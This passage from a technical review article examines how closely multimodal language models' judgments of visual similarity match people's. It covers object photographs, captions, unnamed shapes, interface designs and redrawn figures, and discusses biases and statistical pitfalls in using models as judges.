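For the image test, the researchers used two photographs of each object, one cropped onto a grey background and one from THINGS with its natural background. They had no human ratings of these pairs, so they calculated distances between the 55 objects that appeared in both collections, using the 49 dimensions that summarise people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. The models rated the photographs directly, then in a separate run described each photograph and rated the descriptions. The table shows how well each set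 of ratings correlated with the human distances.

| Model | Grey background: image | Grey background: own description | Natural background: image | Natural background: own description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.533 | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 0.518 | 0.635 | 0.529 | 0.613 |

Every model matched people better when it used its own descriptions than when it rated the images. GPT-4o did even better when given only the object's name (0.686), and GloVe was almost as good (0.678). People's word ratings correlated with the image-based distances at 0.729.

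The choice of human data probably favoured judging from words. The 49 dimensions describe each kind of object, such as a cow, and not the particular cow in the photograph the models saw. Anything a model noticed about that animal's colour or pose could only lower its score. The researchers had also shrunk the photographs to 150 by 150 pixels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o knew how people group kinds of object, but weak evidence of how well it compared two particular images.

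GPT-4o's image ratings did contain something that its word ratings lacked. The two sets of ratings correlated with each other at 0.527 for the photographs with natural backgrounds. A partial correlation estimates how well the image ratings (I) match the human distances (H) once the word ratings (W) have explained what they can:

r = (r_HI − r_HW·r_IW) / √[(1 − r_HW²)(1 − r_IW²)] = (0.606 − 0.686 × 0.527) / √[(1 − 0.686²)(1 − 0.527²)] ≈ 0.40

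If the image ratings reflected only the objects' names, this would be close to zero. The same published correlations imply that averaging the ranks from the two sets of ratings would give a correlation of about 0.74, higher than either set alone. A researcher who wants to predict how people group objects could therefore ask the model both ways and combine the answers.

The models' judgments also matched people's better for pairs from the same broad category than for pairs from different ones. GPT-4o's ratings of the photographs with natural backgrounds correlated with the human distances at 0.592 for pairs such as a cow and a goat, but at 0.358 for pairs such as a cow and a phone. When judging words, the best-performing models gave ratings close to zero to most pairs from different categories, while people judged some of these pairs to be more related than others.

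### Differences between people

No model in the study both matched the human average well and varied as much as people do. The researchers measured agreement within each group of raters with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gives identical ratings and was 0.49 for the eight people. The models that came closest to the human average on words were much more consistent than the people were. The models whose ratings varied more like people's, including GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, matched the average less well.

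GPT-4o's image ratings had about the right amount of variation (0.44 to 0.50), but random answers can vary just as much. People's judgments are more consistent, since a person who compares objects by shape will do so from one pair to the next. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, changed how well the simulated participants agreed with each other but had little effect on how well they matched people. The made-up identities didn't help either, and GPT-4o's correlation with people on words rose from 0.740 to 0.758 when the researchers removed them.

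The better models agreed with individual people about as well as another person would. Ratings from pairs of people correlated at between 0.36 and 0.65, and many simulated participants matched people within the same range, at up to 0.63. But when the researchers mapped all the raters, the people mostly clustered together and no model overlapped with them. Twenty-four runs of GPT-4o are thus more like one slightly unusual person answering 24 times than like 24 people. The comparison included only eight people, so the true range of human opinion could be wider.

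### Why captions work

Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, tested which captions and which language models best capture how people respond to scenes. They used one set of captions written by crowd workers and five sets written by MLLMs, and turned each caption into an embedding with five language models trained only on text. They compared these embeddings with brain scans of eight people looking at 906 photographs. The same people had arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity.

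In brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, the best caption embeddings predicted activity almost as well as features from image networks. On the similarity arrangements, some caption embeddings matched people better than any of the image features. Those features came from two network designs, each trained in three ways, including CLIP's method. The best combination scored close to the lower end of the estimated range for the highest achievable score. The researchers chose the best layer of each model for each participant, so all of these scores are somewhat too high.

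Language models trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings consistently matched people's judgments better than models trained to predict the next word, including the fairly recent Llama 3.1. The match was also best at intermediate layers, just after the point where earlier research suggests that language models begin to represent grammar and meaning. Both findings suggest that the meaning of the whole caption predicts people's judgments.

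Captions by MLLMs matched the similarity arrangements better than the crowd workers' captions did, which averaged 11 words. For one photograph, a worker wrote only that a train was coming down the tracks in the country, while Qwen2.5-VL mentioned a yellow and black freight train under a cloudy sky. A model has to detect the colours before it can describe them, so a caption like this carries visual information as well as the names of objects. The success of captions shows that words can express much of what people compare in varied scenes, but not that a model can do without processing the image.

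### Topping up a human dataset

McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, tested whether a model's answers could fill the gaps in a small human dataset. They used GPT-3.5, a text-only model, because GPT-4's image input was not yet widely available. They took 1.46 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS and gave the model the names of the same objects. The model tended to choose objects in certain positions in the list, so they asked about each triplet in every order and used the most common answer.

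They then fitted object embeddings to different mixtures of human and GPT-3.5 choices and compared the resulting similarities with those from a separate set of 1.46 million human choices. The table shows the correlations.

| Share of the human choices used | Human choices alone | Topped up with GPT-3.5 to 1.46 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.437 |
| 12.5% | 0.853 | 0.507 |
| 25% | 0.897 | 0.585 |
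| 50% | 0.924 | 0.750 |
| 75% | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| 87.5% | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| 100% | 0.933 | – |

Adding GPT-3.5's answers made the result worse at every mixture. An eighth of the human data alone produced embeddings close to the best available, and adding seven times as many model answers moved them most of the way towards the model's judgements. On an alternative measure based on cosine similarity, adding model answers also made the result worse when human data were scarce, but made almost no difference once people supplied three-quarters of the choices.

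The model's answers also saved little money. They cost $722 in total, while an eighth of the human choices would cost about $910 before fees, at the half a cent per choice that THINGS participants earned. That eighth gave a correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.437 for the model's answers.

Adding a model's answers to human data can make an estimate worse, because the model's errors may all be in the same direction. Suppose researchers want to know how often people group objects by use rather than by colour, and the true figure is 60%. A sample of 100 human choices will typically be off by about five percentage points. If a model always groups by use, adding 700 of its answers gives an estimate of about 95%. The larger sample has less random error, but its estimate is 35 points too high. With this mix of human and model answers, adding the model's answers would help only if the model's own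 figure were within about 5.5 points of the true one.

The human dimensions that GPT-3.5 captured least well included "red", "colourful" and "wood/brownish", probably because it was given only the objects' names while people saw photographs. An MLLM given the photographs may do better, though Gemini Pro Vision's choices produced no dimensions for particular colours either.

Researchers who use both human and model answers should record which ones came from people, so that they can correct the model's errors with prediction-powered inference. The two can also get mixed without the researchers' knowledge, since some crowd workers use language models for their tasks. In McKnight and Fyshe's data, replacing a quarter of the human choices with model choices lowered the correlation only from 0.933 to 0.887, so a little contamination would have a limited effect.

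### Objects with invented names

Most of these experiments used things with familiar names, which makes it hard to tell whether a model needs the names. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, made images of 90 objects and gave each an invented name. Thirty of the objects were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich". Another 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and the last 30 resembled nothing in the real world. They then altered each object in 11 ways, such as changing its colour, texture, shape or number of parts, in up to 20 steps of increasing strength, which gave 19,176 images.

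Five MLLMs saw an original image with an invented name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people answered the same question about 800 of the pairs. Models and people largely agreed on which alterations mattered most, with correlations from 0.69 for Idefics3 8B to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini. Both accepted the name more readily when the texture had changed than when parts were missing.

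However, the models' ratings were much too high. Halfway through the 20 steps, people's average rating had fallen below 3 for objects with missing parts or distorted shapes, while most of the models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. By the last step, people rated the wholly new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, but the models rated both about the same. Qwen2-VL 7B gave a 6 to 30% of pairs of entirely different objects, mostly when the second object was wholly new.

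Changing the colour had almost no effect on four of the models, whose ratings stayed close to 7. That is reasonable for this question, because a blue chair is still a chair, but the models might still rate a red chair and a blue one as looking different. The study is good evidence that models extend names too readily to unfamiliar objects, but only indirect evidence about visual similarity. The researchers also found flaws in 18 of 100 randomly chosen alterations that they had made with AI image generators, such as changes of shape or texture.

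### Matching things that have no name

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models depend on names. A model sees a marked item in one image and has to find its match among four marked items in another, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some items have common names, such as a bicycle pedal, a star or a celebrity's face. Others have no common name, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame, a random squiggle or the face of a person who does not exist.

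The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL 8B. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing the option whose internal representation is closest to that of the marked item, regardless of the model's answer.

| Item to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object part with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object part without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
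| Familiar shape | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggle | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrity's face | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown face | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

Some of the drop in accuracy comes from squiggles being harder to tell apart than stars and circles. But the right squiggle could still be identified from the model's internal representations 86.1% of the time, so the model had much of the information it needed and failed to use it. Asking it to reason in words lowered its accuracy, because it made up descriptions of the squiggles that led to wrong answers.

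The researchers then taught a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 2B, a name for each squiggle, without training it to match squiggles. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor", and to 62.8% when they were random strings of characters. The names carried no information about shape, so this is strong evidence that the model matched the squiggles by name.

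Names were not essential for matching, though. After training on 1,000 matching problems with squiggles, the same model matched new squiggles of similar complexity 98.7% of the time and simple mazes 99%, although the training included no mazes. It also improved by 16 percentage points on faces. MLLMs can apparently learn to compare shapes directly, but their usual training does little to reward this. All the models in this study were small and open-weight, and the larger ones generally did better on squiggles, so current commercial models may depend less on names.

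### Predictions that separate naming from seeing

Similarity ratings need separate tests, because a model could match squiggles accurately and still weigh their features differently from people. One test uses two photographs of the same mug, with its colour changed from red to blue in one of them. A judge that compared only the names of objects would give the red and blue mugs the same rating as two identical red mugs, while people asked about appearance would give them a lower one. But a lower rating from a model would not prove that it had compared the colours visually, because it could have compared the descriptions "red mug" and "blue mug" instead.

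Experiments can use shades of colour to test whether a judge relies on colour words or on the colours themselves. Suppose three mugs go from green towards blue in two steps that are equally easy to see, and most people call the first two green and the third blue. A judge that relied on colour words would rate the two green mugs as nearly identical and the second and third as clearly different, while one that relied on the colours themselves would give both pairs about the same rating. People may fall somewhere in between. Marjieh and colleagues cite evidence that Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, distinguish two blues faster when the blues have different names. A good proxy's ratings would change at the boundary between colour names by as much as people's do.

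Words are of little use for comparing textures that have no names of their own. For example, 20 close-ups of plaster that anyone would describe as rough and grey make 190 pairs. A judge working from short descriptions would give nearly all of these pairs the same rating, so its correlation with people's ratings would be close to zero. A judge that compared the surfaces could still rank the pairs roughly as people do. Researchers could then give some of the textures the same invented name and see whether the model's ratings of the pairs that share it rise more than people's.

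Existing studies cover only parts of this. Ogg and colleagues replaced images with descriptions, but for different kinds of object. Tür and colleagues changed objects' colours, but asked about names. Shahgir and colleagues used unnamed shapes, but measured accuracy and collected no human similarity ratings. Evidence on colour from similarity judgments is mixed. GPT-4o gave hue little weight when Sanders and colleagues had it rate rocks, but gave colour too much weight in Wijntjes and Zhao's study of materials. None of these studies includes the test with shades or the one with plaster.

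The furniture shop could run a version of the plaster test on its 200 items by having the MLLM judge the chairs once from the photographs and once from its own captions. If the model agreed clearly better with customers when it used the photographs, it would be using something that its captions leave out. If it did just as well with the captions, the shop could save a lot of money by captioning each of its 2,000 photographs and comparing the captions with a text embedding, instead of asking the model about almost two million pairs.

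## Models used as similarity judges in working evaluations

Most of the studies described so far test how models judge images. Other projects already use MLLMs as judges because they need thousands of similarity judgments, for example to rank image generators, and they check only a small sample against human judgments. These samples give evidence of how well fairly recent models agree with people on images that someone had a practical reason to compare.

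### Interface designs

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI-generated screens for websites and apps repeat one another. To choose a scoring method, the researchers showed three reviewers 100 cases, each with two pairs of designs, and asked which pair was more alike, with ties allowed. They ignored individual tie votes and counted a case as tied if the remaining votes split evenly, which left 80 cases with a clear answer.

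| Method | Cases answered | Matches with the pooled choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, the best of six MLLM judges | 78 | 69 | 88.5% |
| Panel of all six MLLMs | 76 | 66 | 86.8% |
| Best embedding method | 80 | 66 | 82.5% |
| UIClip, a version of CLIP for screenshots | 80 | 59 | 73.8% |
| Gemini embedding of the whole page | 80 | 49 | 61.3% |

The best embedding method divides both pages into sections, matches the sections across pages and compares each matched pair. The researchers trained it to respond to layout changes and ignore changes such as new text or spacing.

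The percentages slightly overstate the MLLMs' performance, because they leave out cases in which a judge called a tie or the panel had no clear majority. The panel and the best embedding method agreed with the reviewers on the same number of cases, and Grok agreed with them on only three more. But the researchers chose the embedding method partly by its score on these cases, so its performance is overstated too. These results are strong evidence that MLLMs beat ordinary embeddings here, but only weak evidence that they beat a specially trained one.

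Two reviewers who both made a choice agreed 85.0% of the time on average. Grok agreed with the reviewers' pooled answer 88.5% of the time, but a pooled answer is less noisy than one reviewer's, so the higher figure does not show that Grok did better than a person. If each reviewer independently gave the better answer about 92% of the time, two reviewers would agree about 85% of the time, and a reviewer would match the majority of three others about 90% of the time. By this estimate, Grok was about as good as one more reviewer.

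Rusia and colleagues still chose the embedding method for their leaderboard, because Grok had trouble with a second test. They edited designs in three steps, each moving the design further from its original or closer to a fixed reference, so the similarity score should fall or rise at every step. The embedding score moved the right way in all 18 sequences, while Grok's ratings stalled or reversed in three. The researchers had used these sequences to settle the details of the embedding method, so its perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. Grok's failures still matter for tracking gradual changes, but they occurred when it gave ratings, not when it made choices, as it did in the test where it performed well.

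### Redrawn pictures and figures

In *The Image Reconstruction Game*, Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a target picture to an image generator that could not see it. The describing model then compared each attempt with the target and sent corrections, for up to ten turns. The 140 targets included simple shapes, geometry diagrams, charts and photographs. Three MLLMs (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL 30B) rated the similarity of the attempts to the targets from 0 to 10 and chose whether the first or the last attempt was closer. Three of the paper's authors did the same for all 140 episodes played by one pairing of models.

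| Judge | Correlation with people's ratings | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.41 | About chance |
| One annotator with another | 0.48 | 65.2% |

The three annotators did not agree closely with each other, so no judge could have matched them all well. If the researchers compared the models with the average of the three annotators' ratings, a fourth annotator's ratings should correlate with that average at about 0.59. GPT-5.2 would then agree with the average slightly less than another person would.

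On average, all three models gave higher scores than people did, but the difference depended on the type of picture. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.40 on the harder bar charts, where people averaged 5.17, and 4.80 on the harder function graphs, where people averaged 5.33. Someone relying on GPT-5.2 would conclude that the system copied bar charts far better than function graphs, although people rated the two almost equally. Each average covers only ten episodes, but if the pattern holds, subtracting the same amount from every GPT-5.2 score would not bring its scores in line with people's.

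GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 also wrote the descriptions in the game, so they might have rated pictures made from their own descriptions too highly. When Google's Gemini model drew the pictures, Qwen3 rated the results of GPT-5.2's descriptions 0.89 points higher, on average, than the results of its own. GPT-5.2 rated the results of its own descriptions 1.07 points higher than Qwen3's, and Claude, which had written none, rated them 0.74 points higher. The 0.33-point difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could reflect a mild bias towards its own work, or GPT-5.2 may have detected real differences that Claude missed. People rated only pictures made from GPT-5.2's descriptions, so their ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

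Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixel to Coding*, found a much closer match between models and people. They asked 24 MLLMs to write code to reproduce a scientific figure. Three other models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then compared each result with the original, giving up to 20 points each for chart type, layout, text, data and style. Twelve experts scored 1,000 pairs of figures in the same way. The three models' average scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.826.

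The correlation was highest for chart type (0.883) and text (0.855), which a judge can check largely by naming the chart type and reading the text. It was lower for data (0.783) and style (0.747). The experts' agreement with one another was 0.766, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The scoring scheme probably helped, because it specified exactly what human and model judges should compare. The figures probably also varied more in quality than the redrawn pictures did, because they came from 24 models of widely differing ability, while people in the reconstruction game rated the work of a single pairing. A judge can easily tell a near-perfect copy from a chart of the wrong type, and many such cases raise the correlation even if the judge is poor at ranking two similar copies.

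Two judges whose scores both correlated with the experts' at about 0.8 still differed widely in how high they scored. For figures that the model Kimi K2.5 had reproduced in the programming language R, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 82.60 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 62.64. If the pass mark were an average of 70, Kimi would pass with GPT-5.1 and fail with Gemini.

### When people see no difference

The clearest case of disagreement comes from *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studied the cultural values that generated images convey, such as whether a picture of a classroom suggests equality or hierarchy between teacher and students. In one test, three people and three MLLMs compared 60 pairs of images, each pair made by different generators from the same prompt. They said which image expressed a given value more strongly, or that the two were about the same.

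Two people gave the same answer 54% of the time on average, and two models did so 74% of the time. But the models' majority answer matched people's majority answer on only 38% of the pairs. The best single model, a version of Gemini, matched people's majority answer on half of them.

Most of the disagreement was about ties. A majority of people said "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, while a majority of models said so for five. When most people chose an image, most models chose the same one in 22 of 30 pairs. The two majorities agreed on 23 pairs (38%) overall, including only one that both called "about the same."

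The question concerned the strength of evidence for a value, not overall similarity. Two images can look different and still be equally strong evidence for a value such as equality, so a model that tends not to call them equal here may not have that tendency when it compares appearance. In Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues' material study, Qwen3.8 had the opposite tendency and reported differences in gloss less often than people did. *Design Creativity Bench* cannot show which tendency is more common, because Rusia and colleagues left the 20 tied cases out of their comparison.

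The same models agreed with people much more about whether an image expressed a value at all than about how strongly it did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.65 for presence and 0.15 for strength. Lyu and colleagues therefore used the models to judge only whether a value was present. For that question, people were mostly reviewing evidence that the models had proposed, which may have raised agreement.

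A forced choice would not reveal a model's reluctance to call images equal, because people have to choose too. On an evenly matched pair, people's votes would split, while the models might all pick the same image. The furniture shop might want to show a customer both alternatives when two chairs are equally close to the one out of stock, but models like these would almost always pick one. The shop could instead ask the model to rate each chair's similarity to the out-of-stock chair, then use customers' answers to decide how small a difference in ratings should count as a tie.

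### Asking twice with the images swapped

A model's answer can also depend on where an image appears. Suppose a model compares two photo editors on 100 photographs, always with editor A's version on the left. On 70 photographs, it chooses by what the images show, and each editor wins 35. On the other 30, it can't decide and picks the left image. Editor A wins 65 to 35 only because its versions were on the left.

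If the researcher asks again with the images swapped, the 30 undecided photographs go to editor B, and A loses 35 to 65. Averaged over the two rounds, each editor wins 50. The 30 answers that changed also show how often position decided the result.

Randomly putting each editor's version on the left in half of the comparisons would remove A's advantage on average without extra questions. But the answers for the 30 photographs would still depend on position, and the researcher would not know which photographs those were. More images also mean more possible orders. Each case in *Design Creativity Bench* has eight possible orders, because either pair can come first and either design can come first within each pair.

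Lyu and colleagues asked each model about every pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was the same both times. In the example, this would keep the 70 reliable answers. But if the model guessed at random on the other 30 photographs instead of picking the left image, about 15 of those guesses would match by luck and be counted. A changed answer may also mean that the model rates the two images about equally. Discarding these answers instead of counting them as ties can make a model look more decisive than it is.

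Lyu and colleagues compared people's answers only with model answers that were the same in both orders, and most of those still differed from people's.

### Agreement among models

A researcher who had only the models' answers about cultural values would have seen them agree 74% of the time and might have trusted the answers. The reconstruction game could give a similar impression. GPT-5.2's and Claude's ratings correlated at 0.76 with each other, but at only 0.56 and 0.51 with people's. Some of that difference arises because people's ratings are noisy, and because the 0.76 covers all four pairings of models in the game, which differed more in quality than the one pairing people rated. But models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

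Averaging several models' answers reduces only the errors they don't share. If each of three judges makes errors with a variance of 2, half of it shared with the other judges and half its own, averaging the three lowers the variance to 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. Adding more judges cannot lower it below the shared variance of 1.

In two of these studies, a group of models did no better than its best member. The three judges of scientific figures reached 0.826 together, but Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.837 alone. The panel of six did slightly worse than Grok on the interface designs. A group can still be a sensible choice when nobody knows in advance which model is best, since the weakest judge of the figures, GPT-5.1, reached 0.793.

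*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced Omni-StoryBench, a benchmark in which AI systems continue a children's story with an illustration, narration and speech. Three multimodal language models score each illustration, partly on how well it matches the real next page. The paper describes these scores as diagnostic and not as a replacement for human evaluation.

Finding that the scores agreed with DreamSim, the measure trained on the NIGHTS choices, would not make them a replacement either. Suppose a model's scores correlate with DreamSim's at 0.7, and DreamSim's correlate with people's at 0.7. The lowest possible correlation between the model and people is

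r_min = r_MD·r_DP − √[(1 − r_MD²)(1 − r_DP²)] = 0.7 × 0.7 − √(0.51 × 0.51) = −0.02

where M is the model, D is DreamSim and P is people. The model could therefore match DreamSim fairly well and have no relation to people's judgments at all. This could happen if the model and DreamSim agreed mainly about background and drawing style, while people cared whether the main character still looked like the same child. Even two correlations of 0.9 would guarantee only 0.62.

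The correlation between DreamSim and people would also have to be measured on storybook illustrations, because DreamSim may match people less well on drawings than on NIGHTS. That would require human ratings of illustrations, and a researcher who had those could compare the model with people directly.

Chen and colleagues make this kind of inference about LPIPS. Of the four older measures they tested, LPIPS had the strongest rank correlation with the judge models' pooled scores in three of the four programming languages. They conclude that LPIPS aligns best with human preferences, but this comparison included no human ratings. It also used average scores for each of the 24 models that wrote the code, and code that failed to run worsened a model's average on both LPIPS and the judges' scores. The two would therefore correlate to some extent even if they disagreed about every figure that the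 code did produce.

### From whole systems to single pairs

The people in these studies may not represent those whose judgments matter. The annotators in the reconstruction game knew what the study was about and had probably seen many of the generators' typical mistakes. The experts who scored the scientific figures had at least three years' experience making such diagrams, and they may have noticed errors in the data that a casual reader would miss. Neither group's answers can show whether a model would match the judgments of, for example, a furniture shop's customers.

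Most of the samples are also small. With 60 pairs, the measured agreement of 38% between models and people could plausibly reflect a true rate from about 26% to 50%. The 80 interface cases and 140 redrawn pictures are enough to detect a large failure, but not to choose between two judges with close scores or to test each type of image separately.

A judge can also rank whole systems correctly while making many errors on single images. In the reconstruction game, the three models largely agreed on the order of the four pairings, but Hakimov and colleagues consider even the best judge too unreliable for decisions about single episodes. Hyeon and colleagues similarly say their human evaluation supports broad comparisons between systems but warn against relying on small differences in rank.

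Suppose one generator's pictures are truly one point more similar to their targets than another's, and a model's rating of each picture has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model rates one picture from each generator, it will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If it rates 140 pictures from each, the average ratings will almost never be in the wrong order.

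Averaging ratings cancels out only random errors. If a model rates copied bar charts too generously, as GPT-5.2 may have done, a generator that draws more of them will gain an unfair advantage however many pictures the model rates. Averaging doesn't help the furniture shop even with random errors, because each customer sees the recommendation for one chair.
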